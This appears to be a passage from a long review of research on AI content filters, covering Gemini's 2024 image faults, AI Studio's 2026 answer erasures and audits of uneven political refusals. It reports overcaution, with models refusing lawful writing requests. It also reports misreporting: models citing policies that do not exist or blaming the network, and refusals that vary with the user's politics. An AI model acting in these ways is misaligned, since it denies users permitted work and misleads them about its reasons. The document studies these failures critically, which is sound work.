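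Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the problem in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* by running about 575,000 texts through five moderation systems. Most were online comments and tweets, and the rest were longer, mainly summaries of films and television episodes. They tagged texts related to any of nine identity groups and looked only at texts that the datasets' labels or age ratings marked as acceptable.

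Their measure is a ratio. For a given group, they divide the false positive rate on texts about that group by the false positive rate on all texts:

suppression = (false positive rate for the group) / (overall false positive rate)

A value of 1 means the system wrongly flags the group's texts as often as any others, and a value of 2 means it does so twice as often. Google's system and Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, return scores instead of flags, so the researchers used the ratio of median scores for those two. The table gives the group with the highest ratio for each system.

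| System | Worst-hit group, comments and tweets | Worst-hit group, longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 6.44 |
| Llama Guard 2 | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 1.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku as a moderator | White people, 1.97 | Men, 3.10 |
| Google Cloud | Non-Christian religions, 1.21 | Non-Christian religions, 3.50 |
| Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 |

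Overall, OpenAI's system flagged 19% of acceptable texts, Llama Guard 20% and Claude 30%. A ratio of 2.19 on OpenAI's system therefore means it flagged roughly four in ten acceptable comments about non-Christian religions.

White people and men are at the top of the table, which is odd for a table about minorities. The result for men is probably the weakest. The researchers' software was only 77% accurate at recognising text about men, against at least 92% for every other group. For films, they built the category partly from lists of films about brothers, kings and princes, and films about kings tend to include battles. OpenAI's ratio of 6.44 is also based on only 97 wrongly flagged texts.

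Anigboro and colleagues found high suppression across all the systems only for text about non-Christian religions. In comments and tweets, text about marginalised groups was generally suppressed more than text about their counterparts, except that text about white people was suppressed more than text about non-white people. The pattern was less clear in the longer texts, which are closer to what novelists and screenwriters write. When the researchers controlled for length, slurs and type of text, most systems still made more errors on text about nearly every group, including men and white people. Text about Christians and straight people was mostly unaffected.

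The audit supports the claim that mentioning almost any identity, minority or majority, makes a false flag more likely. Minorities are probably still affected more, because a comedian whose act is about being Muslim has to mention it, while one whose background nobody remarks on can perform without naming any group.

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn’t Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), researchers gave GPT-3.5 invented biographies of its users. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from younger, female and Asian-American personas. Many of those refusals may have been justified, but a user's age or sex is a poor reason to refuse.

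#### Later tests

All of these systems are old now, and the newer evidence is mixed. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of it, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. That is an improvement, but encyclopedia text is about the easiest test of how a filter handles sensitive subjects, and stand-up is written in a very different style.

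*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) covers both guardrails, which check text while people use a model, and filters that remove text from the data before training. Both flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, even though organisations on different continents had built them around different lists of harms. People who reviewed the text flagged by the guardrails would have kept 91.3% of it. As in the worked example in the first section, this is the share of flags that are false, not the share of all decisions.

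*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) presents the best challenge to the bias claim. It tests language models as hate speech detectors, comparing ordinary samples of text with sentences that differ only in the group they name. On the ordinary samples, the Chinese model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the wording was held constant, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 7.8), so much of the original gap came from the wording of the samples. Similarly, most of the false flags on text about gay people involved reclaimed slurs or words with a second, innocent meaning.

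If this holds more widely, filters respond mainly to words and only a little to the group. That is a partial defence of the companies, but it wouldn't have helped the comedian who lost the gay language, because the reclaimed slurs were presumably part of the act. A rule that treats a sentence the same for everyone still most affects people who use the flagged words about themselves.

Satire has a related problem because it often repeats what it attacks. Another model, MiniMax, wrongly marked as hateful 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, even though its explanations showed that it had recognised the quotations. These errors were spread evenly across groups.

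### Other reasons for bland writing

The comedians' second large complaint was that the jokes were bad. Six called the writing bland or generic, and one comedian compared it to cruise-ship comedy from the 1950s, "but a bit less racist". The chatbots averaged 54.6 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Comedians found them useful for structure and quick first drafts, and usually wrote the punchlines themselves.

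Many of the comedians attributed this to causes other than the filters. Some thought that a model trained to predict the most likely next word would rarely produce anything surprising. Others said that good material comes from a performer's own life, or depends on who is on stage and in which city. One thought the training data contained too little work by Black writers for the model to imitate a Black comedian's voice. Most of the group believed that different filtering could fix the refusals, but not these problems.

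One comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, and the model still named the characters Maria, Evan and Lexi. Another set a scene in Sweden and got names that weren't typically Swedish. No safety policy forbids Swedish names, so the names most likely came from the training data.

Koenitz and colleagues saw something similar in 2026, with much stronger models and few refusals. One task asked for an interactive story in which a flamingo and a turtle help a lonely child. The story came out tame without a filter blocking anything. Every path led to some kind of happy ending, which left the player with little real choice.

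The filters may still be partly responsible. Mirowski and colleagues didn't compare the same model with and without its safeguards, so their study can't show how much the safeguards contributed. The two explanations also overlap, because companies filter training data too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* found that people would have kept 88.5% of the text that such filters flagged. If those filters remove writing by and about minorities, the model will write minority characters badly even when nothing blocks the request. Safety training may also reduce the variety of a model's ideas, which a later section discusses.

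Some writers object to AI for reasons that looser filters wouldn't address. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) surveyed 137 professional fiction writers, with an unusually large share of queer and disabled people because of how participants were recruited. In the queer and disabled group, 72% expected AI's effect on their industry to be very negative, compared with 52% of the others. The researchers closely analysed written answers from 16 of the writers, who mainly objected that AI companies had trained on copyrighted books without permission and that a model without a writer's experiences couldn't help them express anything of their own.

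## Google Gemini: altered images in 2024, erased text in 2026

One of the comedians in the previous section got a monologue for a white man but not for an Asian woman. In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini complained of the opposite problem, that it drew historically white figures as people of colour and sometimes refused to draw white people at all. Google admitted the faults within days. In 2026, Gemini's users complained about erased and refused text, but the evidence for those complaints is much patchier.

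### Two faults in the image generator

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using a separate text-to-image model, Imagen 2. Within three weeks, people were sharing the app's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions these pictures and the app's apparent refusals to draw white people. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from drawing people.

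Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, writing that Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This is a sensible default, since a picture of a person has to show a skin colour even when the prompt doesn't mention one.

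The diversity tuning failed because it didn't account for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong. A prompt for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention skin colour, but the date and place largely determine it. Raghavan accepted that Gemini should draw historical settings accurately, and that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

Raghavan also wrote that, over time, the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts entirely because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

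Users can see a refusal, but the diversity tuning changed images without telling them. A user could see that a picture of a Viking was wrong, but nobody could tell whether Google's tuning had changed who appeared in a picture of a modern office, so the complaints came from requests where users could compare the image with historical fact. Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean either that Google had trained the model to vary people or that it was rewriting users' prompts before they reached the model.

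Raghavan denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group. He didn't explain why so many of the complaints concerned white people, when general over-caution should have affected requests for every group. One guess is that the model had learned to treat a request for white people as a request to leave others out. Raghavan also gave no figures for how often either fault occurred. The post is still far better evidence than the screenshots, because Google could see how its system worked and had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

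### Anger from several directions

Elon Musk and other self-described opponents of "woke" politics spread the examples on X, according to an essay in TIME, and some users accused Google of bias against white people. The essay notes that progressives had earlier been angry about the opposite problem, image generators that drew stereotyped pictures of Africans, other minorities and women. Google's tuning was presumably meant to prevent that.

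Commentators also disagreed about motive. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith attempt that went wrong. Both could be right, because a team that worries mostly about images showing too little diversity may not test whether they show too much.

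The TIME essay called the outrage on both sides selective and objected more broadly to vague definitions of harm. Its writers asked ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American stand-up comedian whom a court convicted of obscenity in the 1960s. Both chatbots praised Bruce for challenging social norms, then refused to give examples of the material that had done so. A question or two about one comedian is a small test, but the refusals had nothing to do with drawing white people, and ChatGPT was as cautious as Gemini, so Google's diversity tuning can't have been the whole problem.

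Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further than Raghavan in a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024). He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", called this "completely unacceptable", and promised new product guidelines and better testing before launches.

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in late August 2024, with a newer image model and at first only for paying subscribers. For the previous six months, it had responded to over-refusal by refusing every request for a picture with a person in it. That was probably the right decision for a feature that was producing pictures of Black Nazis, but it also prevented users who had no complaint from generating pictures of dog-walkers and football players.

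### Erased answers in AI Studio

The 2026 complaints began on AI Studio, Google's website where developers can try out Gemini models before building them into their own software. Many people also used it for fiction and role-play. One writer had gone there because the ordinary Gemini app was "already blocking so much".

A forum user called Balinor estimated that AI Studio changed how it handled answers flagged by a filter around 10 or 11 March. Before then, the model stopped writing and the unfinished text stayed on the screen. After the change, a "Content blocked" notice replaced the whole answer, sometimes a second after the text had appeared, as a user complained in *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*.

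A writer can still use half a scene, and the point where it breaks off hints at which sentence triggered the filter. When the filter erases the whole text, the writer loses both the scene and that clue. Users in *Content blocked bug* added that erased answers still counted against their daily quota, and that API customers paid for text they couldn't keep. In the forum's longest discussion of the change, one person had cut their use of AI Studio from three or four hours a day to about one, and a ghostwriter feared for their business.

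A reasonable argument for erasing the text is that stopping halfway through an explanation of how to make a weapon may leave the most useful half on the screen. However, the user has often read that half already, so erasing it adds only modest protection, and a novelist whose text is flagged by mistake loses the whole page.

That discussion, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, contains many examples of apparent false positives, including a baby eating ice cream. One poster couldn't get help installing a proxy, a program that relays internet traffic. Another posted a full blocked scene in which a waiter recommends wine, whiskey and a cheese platter to two adult guests, who order all of it. Elsewhere on the forum, in *False Positive Trigger / Context-Blindness in Safety Layer*, a user describes asking Gemini to play a rude character from a science fiction series.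 The safety layer flagged the character's phrase "hairless ape" as harassment or hate speech.

Some blocks had reasons other than safety. In *Why aren't the developers providing any comments about the new censorship system?*, a user's prompt kept failing until they removed the words "from star wars". The user concluded that it was a copyright block and asked Google to label it as one, since the notice had mentioned only "prohibited content".

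Google replied briefly. A representative wrote in *Content blocked bug* that the change was a "safety check related update", which means the erasures were intended, and later promised to pass the complaints on. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads AI Studio, asked for examples, and users collected screenshots, then posted "daily reminders" for weeks. Kilpatrick later returned to the discussion to say that a different problem, a rash of error messages, should now be fixed.

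### Why the safety sliders didn't help

AI Studio has sliders for four kinds of content: harassment, hate, sexually explicit material and dangerous material. Users turned them all off and still lost their answers. One user asked what the sliders were for in *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don’t actually work?* Kilpatrick replied that they were "a very old set of safety filters", kept as a fallback for early versions of Gemini and mostly no longer relevant.

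Google's documentation explains this better than the reply did. *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers, one of which developers can adjust by choosing, for each category, how risky a text must be before the filter blocks it. According to *Safety and content filters*, these filters can use one score for how probable harm is and another for how severe it would be, which correspond roughly to p and M in the first section's formula. The filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, so anyone who moved a slider to "Off" was probably choosing the setting they already had.

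The other layer is always on, and users can't adjust it. It checks every prompt and response for severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. A waiter selling whiskey doesn't fit any of these examples, so either the compulsory filter was making mistakes or it covered more than Google's examples suggest. The documentation doesn't make clear which. Some users reported that their blocked answers were labeled "OtherBlock" instead of one of the four slider categories, which also suggests a filter that the sliders don't control.

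Compulsory filtering is easy to defend, since the people most eager to switch off a filter on weapons or child abuse are the ones it is meant to stop, but that doesn't justify showing users sliders that do almost nothing. Google's *Safety settings* gives video game dialogue as an example of where a developer might want to allow more dangerous content, so a novelist could reasonably expect the slider for dangerous content to have an effect.

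Briefly's *Google Gemini update breaks content filters* summarises a similar dispute over an earlier update, which cut off apps for survivors of sexual assault even though their developer had allowed material on that subject in the settings panel.

### How far to trust the forum

By 20 November 2026 the long discussion had 322 replies and 22,303 views, according to a list of topics beneath a post by Balinor. That is a lot for a developer forum, but the same few people wrote many of the replies, often just to remind Kilpatrick that they were still waiting. The posts and Google's confirmation are good evidence that AI Studio began erasing flagged answers, but not of how often it did so or how often it was wrong.

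Later in the discussion, one user estimated that at least 70% of the blocks were false positives, because the same request almost always went through on the second or third attempt. But the model writes a new answer each time, so the first may have contained something that the next one left out. The user can't check because the first answer is gone. Even if the estimate is right, an accurate filter can have a higher share of false flags, as in the first section's worked example, where it was 95%.

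Several of the people complaining wrote in Russian and suspected that the filter was stricter with their language. An Iranian user reported that a request blocked repeatedly in Persian went through in English every time. This comparison is close to a proper experiment, and a language bias is plausible because classifiers often have fewer training examples in languages other than English. But a Russian speaker who got a blocked text through in English noticed that the English version was drier. If the model writes tamer prose in English, a filter equally strict in both languages would still block the English less. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to translate a fixed set of finished texts and run both versions through the same filter, which users of AI Studio can't do.

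The reports also conflict. One person who writes sexual role-play thought the filter had become less strict over two months, though the same prompt could pass in one browser tab and fail in another. That user's blocks may not have been false positives under Google's rules. Another person found that the Gemini app translated texts that AI Studio refused to translate, which suggests the two products have different filters.

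Some posters also quoted Gemini's own explanations. After one erasure, Gemini answered that there were "no blocks or filters on my end" and attributed the problem to the network. A model normally can't see what a separate filter has done with its answer, so this explanation was a guess and isn't evidence of the cause. The poster took it as a sign that Google's systems had classified the text differently.

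Forum users sometimes corrected each other. In late March, one announced that Google had responded to the complaints by rewriting its terms to say that AI Studio was "not for consumer use". Others were outraged until someone checked the archive and found the same line in the version of 18 December 2025, almost three months before the erasures began. The earlier date slightly helps Google's case, because people writing stories for fun were using a professional tool whose terms already excluded them, although the ghostwriter had a better claim to use it.

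### The August update to the Gemini app

Most of what is known about the app's later change comes from *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts*, published on 8 September 2026 by The AI Downside, a blog that collects AI's drawbacks. According to the post, Google released a new version of the app around 26 August, and the release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users then complained on Google's support forum that Gemini blocked role-play and ordinary fiction, and that mentioning blood could bring up a crisis helpline.

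The post's oddest example is a question about how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Gemini reportedly treated it as a "security risk" and a possible prompt injection, an attempt to hide instructions to a model inside other text. Attackers often use documents for this, which could explain the mistake. The example comes from one user's report, retold by a blog. No explanation from Google has surfaced, so it is unclear whether Google changed the filter, the model or both.

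According to the blog, the erasures in AI Studio are a sign that the August tightening had spread beyond the phone app. But the erasures started five months before the tightening, so the two sets of complaints need separate explanations.

#### The fall in the rating

The blog's most striking number is a fall in the app's Play Store rating from 4.66 to 3.86, which it attributes to MWM, a company that tracks apps. The obvious reading is that the rating shown in the store collapsed, but that is almost certainly wrong. At the end of May the app had an average of 4.6 from about 35.8 million ratings, according to ClickYourApp's *Google Gemini*. If the store's score were a plain average, pulling that many ratings down from 4.66 to 3.86 would take

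35.8 million × (4.66 − 3.86) / (3.86 − 1) ≈ 10 million

new one-star ratings, in the two weeks before the blog post. Tech Dev Notes, which also tracks the store, recorded one week in which the app gained 638,300 reviews and its overall rating moved by 0.01. On Apple's American store, AppFollow's *Google Gemini* still showed an average of 4.7 after an update on 23 September.

MWM probably averaged only the new reviews. Its *Market intelligence* explicitly uses that measure for another app, from the pharmacy chain CVS. If so, the figure is believable, but it covers only people who chose to leave a review after the update.

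Such drops are also not unusual for Gemini. In June 2026, MWM reported that the app's rating had fallen from 3.66 to 2.87 after a different release, almost exactly the same drop as in August. Complaints that time included poorly aligned Arabic text and a list of cars for sale that the model had made up. New reviews can therefore become more negative for reasons unrelated to filters, and without a count of the August complaints by type, nobody can say how much of that drop was due to refusals.

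#### One user's test

The blog also describes an "Open Letter & Safety Report," based on 26 test cases, that a user posted to Google's developer forum. The user claimed that Gemini blocked harmless character descriptions and prose but allowed explicit anime-style pictures and forbidden text hidden in drawings.

A classifier that is poor at telling harmful from harmless content can easily block harmless material and also let harmful material through. In this test, though, the harmless examples were mostly text and the harmful ones were pictures. Google may well use different classifiers for the two, in which case the text filter was too strict and the image filter was too lax. Loosening the text filter would then help writers without letting more explicit pictures through.

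One person picked the twenty-six cases while looking for failures, so they show that both kinds of failure exist but not how often either occurs. It is also unclear whether the cases concern the August update, because the blog dates the report to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another. The later date is a day after the blog post was published. If 9 August is correct, the user ran the tests more than two weeks before the update came out.

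## Lawful but controversial subjects: uneven refusals

In February 2024, a think tank called The Future of Free Speech published *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, an early test of whether chatbots refuse one side of a political argument more than the other. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) sent 28 prompts to each of five chatbots, on subjects such as abortion, transgender athletes and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Every prompt asked for something lawful, but the chatbots failed to produce the requested text for 41% of the 140 prompts.

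Ten of the prompts asked what arguments some people make for a position, and the chatbots answered 94% of them. The other 18 asked for a Facebook post that took a side, and the chatbots wrote 39% of them. Claude 2 wrote none of the posts and refused 64% of all the prompts. Gemini and Pi, a chatbot from the startup Inflection, each refused 54%, ChatGPT refused 29%, and a chatbot from AI21 Labs refused 7%.

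### Which side the chatbots declined

The 18 posts covered both sides of nine disputes. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women play in women's tournaments and declined to write one against it. Claude, the fifth, declined both. The view the four declined to argue was common among Americans, 69% of whom said in a 2023 Gallup poll that transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth gender. The same four would write against a ban on abortion but not for one. Three would argue that Covid-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory but would not argue that it had.

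The full results are less one-sided than these examples. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked five chatbots for a pair of posts on each of nine disputes, or 45 pairs in all. The chatbots refused both posts in 21 pairs, wrote both in 11, and wrote only one in 13. In all 13, the post they wrote was the one closer to the American left. But those 13 pairs come from only five disputes. If each dispute were equally likely to tilt either way, all five would tilt the same way one time in sixteen. The researchers chose the disputes themselves and call their evidence anecdotal, which seems right.

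The chatbots' explanations didn't always match what they did. In a summary of the study, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) quote a reply in which Pi claimed it couldn't write anything that "takes a stand on controversial historical or political issues". But Pi had written posts that took a stand on abortion, transgender athletes and the origin of Covid-19.

The researchers also scored responses leniently. Asked about the case against transgender athletes, Pi spent 92 of its 147 words explaining why that case was wrong, and this still counted as an answer. Stricter scoring would have shown more unevenness, or at least more lecturing.

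### Fewer refusals in 2025

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ran a larger version in August and September 2025, giving 64 prompts to each of eight models. They added disputes from outside the United States, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign state and whether Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election threatens democracy. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused, with the 2024 figure for the same company's chatbot in the last column.

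| Model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All refused | All refused, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | n/a |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% | n/a |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% | n/a |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% | n/a |

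Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all improved. The size of the change is approximate, because the researchers used more prompts in 2025 and sent them through the API instead of the chat websites. They tested 12 prompts both ways and found no significant difference. They also sent each prompt only once, so a few results may be due to chance.

Most of the remaining refusals concerned Facebook posts. A company has some reason to treat these differently, since a post is ready to publish and someone running fake accounts could request thousands of them. But that person can use Grok, which wrote every post requested. A student who asks Claude for one post on an unpopular side of a debate is more likely to take the refusal as an opinion about that side.

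Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments. All of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, including the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs and Xi Jinping's hold on power.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that refusals fell. They report results by model and type of request but not by side of the debate, so their study doesn't show whether the 2024 imbalance between sides persisted.

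#### Posts for the opposite side

For a companion study, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (2025), Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro used software to turn 50 headlines from American news sites into 264 questions, because they thought hand-picked prompts were a poor guide to how often models restrict speech. They then asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each answer.

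None of the models refused, but some wrote posts for the wrong side. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did this in 22% of the posts that should have argued "no", compared with 6% for Grok 4 and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers asked for a post against keeping $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting, DeepSeek called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture". This silent alteration is fairly harmless because anyone who reads the post will notice it.

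Not all of these reversals look partisan. DeepSeek reversed half of its "no" posts about violence and harm, including one that should have argued against always putting safety first at public events. GPT-4o reversed four of five posts that should have argued against free speech principles. All four models sometimes would not write that people should be ashamed of being bisexual. A model trained to avoid unpleasant or silly positions could produce most of these results without favouring a party. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge which side each post took. In a check, its judgments matched those of human judges 89% of the time, so the smaller differences between models don't mean much.

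### Flyers against governments

Most of the disputes above are between citizens of the same country, but the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) deals with criticism of governments. The Board, an independent body paid for by a trust that Meta funded, reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies, including Meta, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places.

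Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five places, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no laws against it or rarely enforce them. The models refused 14% of requests about these permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.8 to 27.

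The average hides large differences, as the figures for eight of the ten models show.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

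GPT-5.2 refused often but evenly. Llama 4 Maverick never refused a request about a permissive place but refused almost a third of requests about other places. Google made both the most even model in the table and one of the least even, so a company's general attitude to free speech can't fully explain the differences.

#### Policies that don't exist

Several models justified refusals by citing rules that the Board found no sign of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, citing in one refusal a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers against Xi Jinping on the grounds that it didn't produce political advocacy, but it wrote every flyer the Board requested about Trump.

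In other cases the models cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand because of the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarch a crime. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no such law applies.

As the Board points out, a model's explanation is not good evidence of why it refused, but a false explanation still misleads users. A user who reads that a model never criticises politicians has no reason to suspect that it would have criticised a different politician.

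#### Danger, law or something else

The Board worries that companies are exporting censorship, so that someone planning a protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government gets less help than someone protesting against the British one. Its results are consistent with this, but the wording of the flyer prompt suggests a more charitable explanation. The prompt said there was a protest in a country such as Saudi Arabia and asked for a flyer, without mentioning Brisbane. A model could reasonably respond as if the user were about to hand out flyers in Riyadh, where they could be imprisoned for it.

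Two of the Board's other results support this reading. The models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which carry less risk of arrest. The Board also asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When they advised against it, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Even if danger is the reason for refusing, a model could write the flyer and add a warning. Refusing makes the decision for a dissident who probably has better information about the risks than the model.

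Taiwan doesn't fit either explanation. It has strong protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%. Perhaps the models had learned to be careful with anything close to Taiwan's dispute with China, even a flyer against Taiwan's president.

The Board is careful about how much it claims. It used a small number of prompts, all in English, and asked each model only five times to write a flyer about a given leader. It tested the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters turned off, so the results don't show what people see in the chat apps. The Board says it can't tell whether the differences came from training data, later safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture.

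### Refusals that depend on who is asking

The prompts in all of these tests included no information about the user. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, a 2024 study, gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies and found that the user's politics made a large difference to how often it refused.

| Request | Refused, conservative user | Refused, liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| For a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
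| For a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

The rates are high because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused some of the time. Averaged over the two kinds of user, the model refused 60% of conservative requests and 54% of liberal ones. That six-point gap is much smaller than the roughly 30-point gap that depended on who was asking. Researchers call the larger effect sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to the user's apparent views. This is an odd flaw in a safeguard because it most often blocks people trying to understand or practise arguing for a position they don't hold.

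The model's refusals also varied with a much weaker hint of a user's politics, the American football team they supported. The pattern of refusals for each team's fans correlated with the politics of that team's supporters (0.42), and the model treated Dallas Cowboys fans much like declared conservatives. Los Angeles Chargers fans got the most refusals of every kind. The model refused them 10% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on left-leaning requests and 7% more on right-leaning ones.

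Real users rarely introduce themselves with a five-sentence biography, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. But the question has become more important since 2024, because chatbots that remember earlier conversations may know far more about a user than their favourite team.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) suggests that uneven refusals persist in some models but follow a different pattern. It reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout declined the same question more often when the user's biography sounded conservative. GPT-3.5 had refused users on each political side more often when they asked about the other. The Llama refusals clustered on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and were rare on climate, healthcare and gun control.

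*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models' answers moved clearly to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but hardly moved left for a progressive. The paper's explanation is that the default answers to anonymous prompts are already tailored to someone expected to want the Democratic answer. The paper covers the content of answers, not refusals, but if refusals work the same way, some of the left tilt in the 2024 test was a response to the sort of person who runs such tests. Nobody seems to have checked this.

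### What the companies are trying to avoid

Companies have several reasons to be careful with lawful political requests, and some of them predict uneven refusals without any preference for one side.

**Hate speech.** Of the eight companies in the 2025 study, all except xAI ban hateful content. A cautious model that applies such a ban to both sides will refuse to write a post against transgender women in women's sport more often than a post in favour, because the first argues against including a group that hate speech rules usually protect, while the second doesn't attack anyone. Vague rules make this worse. DeepSeek's terms ban content that is "offensive" or "vulgar", and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that no company explained exactly what harm its hate speech rule was meant to prevent.

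Some of this unevenness may be deliberate. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models refused jokes by white people about Black people more often than the reverse, and likewise for rich people joking about the poor and straight people about gay people. Many comedians follow a similar rule. Older models also refused requests aimed at Jews and Muslims more often than those aimed at Christians or atheists, according to *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). A company that acknowledged either pattern could defend it by pointing to which groups face more abuse.

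**Defamation and false claims.** A chatbot that repeats an untrue allegation about a real person may expose its maker to a lawsuit. In the repeated audit by Dai and colleagues, which asked models to repeat Wikipedia text, GPT-5 refused the article on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, because the text might be defamatory. It also refused the article on "tech bros" because it couldn't verify recent claims about real people. Wikipedia had already published both articles, so the legal risk of repeating them looks small.

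In December 2023, Google announced that its chatbot would answer fewer kinds of election questions before the 2024 US election. Anthropic and Mistral also mention elections or civic processes in their rules on misleading content. Refusing every question about candidates is even-handed, but it also withholds plain facts from voters.

**Local law.** AI companies generally tell their users to obey local law. Social media companies have faced conflicting national laws for two decades, and they sometimes block a post only in the country that forbids it. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, and name the country. Such a notice would have made Gemini's refusal about the Thai king much easier to challenge.

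Fear of embarrassment can also lead a company to train its chatbot not to give opinions, since they might end up in the news. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", and in the Board's test the Claude models often declined to give a yes-or-no verdict on a government. Across all ten models, the rate of such refusals was 41% for both restrictive and permissive places.

Critics reply that even lawful caution has drawbacks when a few companies supply most of the chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama measure the companies' rules against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and receive ideas as well as to express them. The treaty binds governments, not companies, and extending the argument from these freedoms to freedom of thought needs separate support, which a later section discusses.

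### Does unequal refusal show intended bias?

The strongest evidence that uneven refusals are intentional comes from Chinese models. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which gives DeepSeek a legal reason to restrict certain subjects, and its models' answers match those rules closely enough that an accident is very unlikely. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused 31% of Wikipedia text on topics censored in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. When the Oversight Board asked for opinions about China's leaders and institutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered favourably all 60 times. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable 84% of the time on China but only 2% on Turkey, so it did not favour governments in general.

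The evidence is much weaker for the Western models. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests to criticise authorities in restrictive places, but sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party did not cause these refusals. When the Board asked whether people should support those authorities, every clear answer the model gave was no, and it usually cited human rights.

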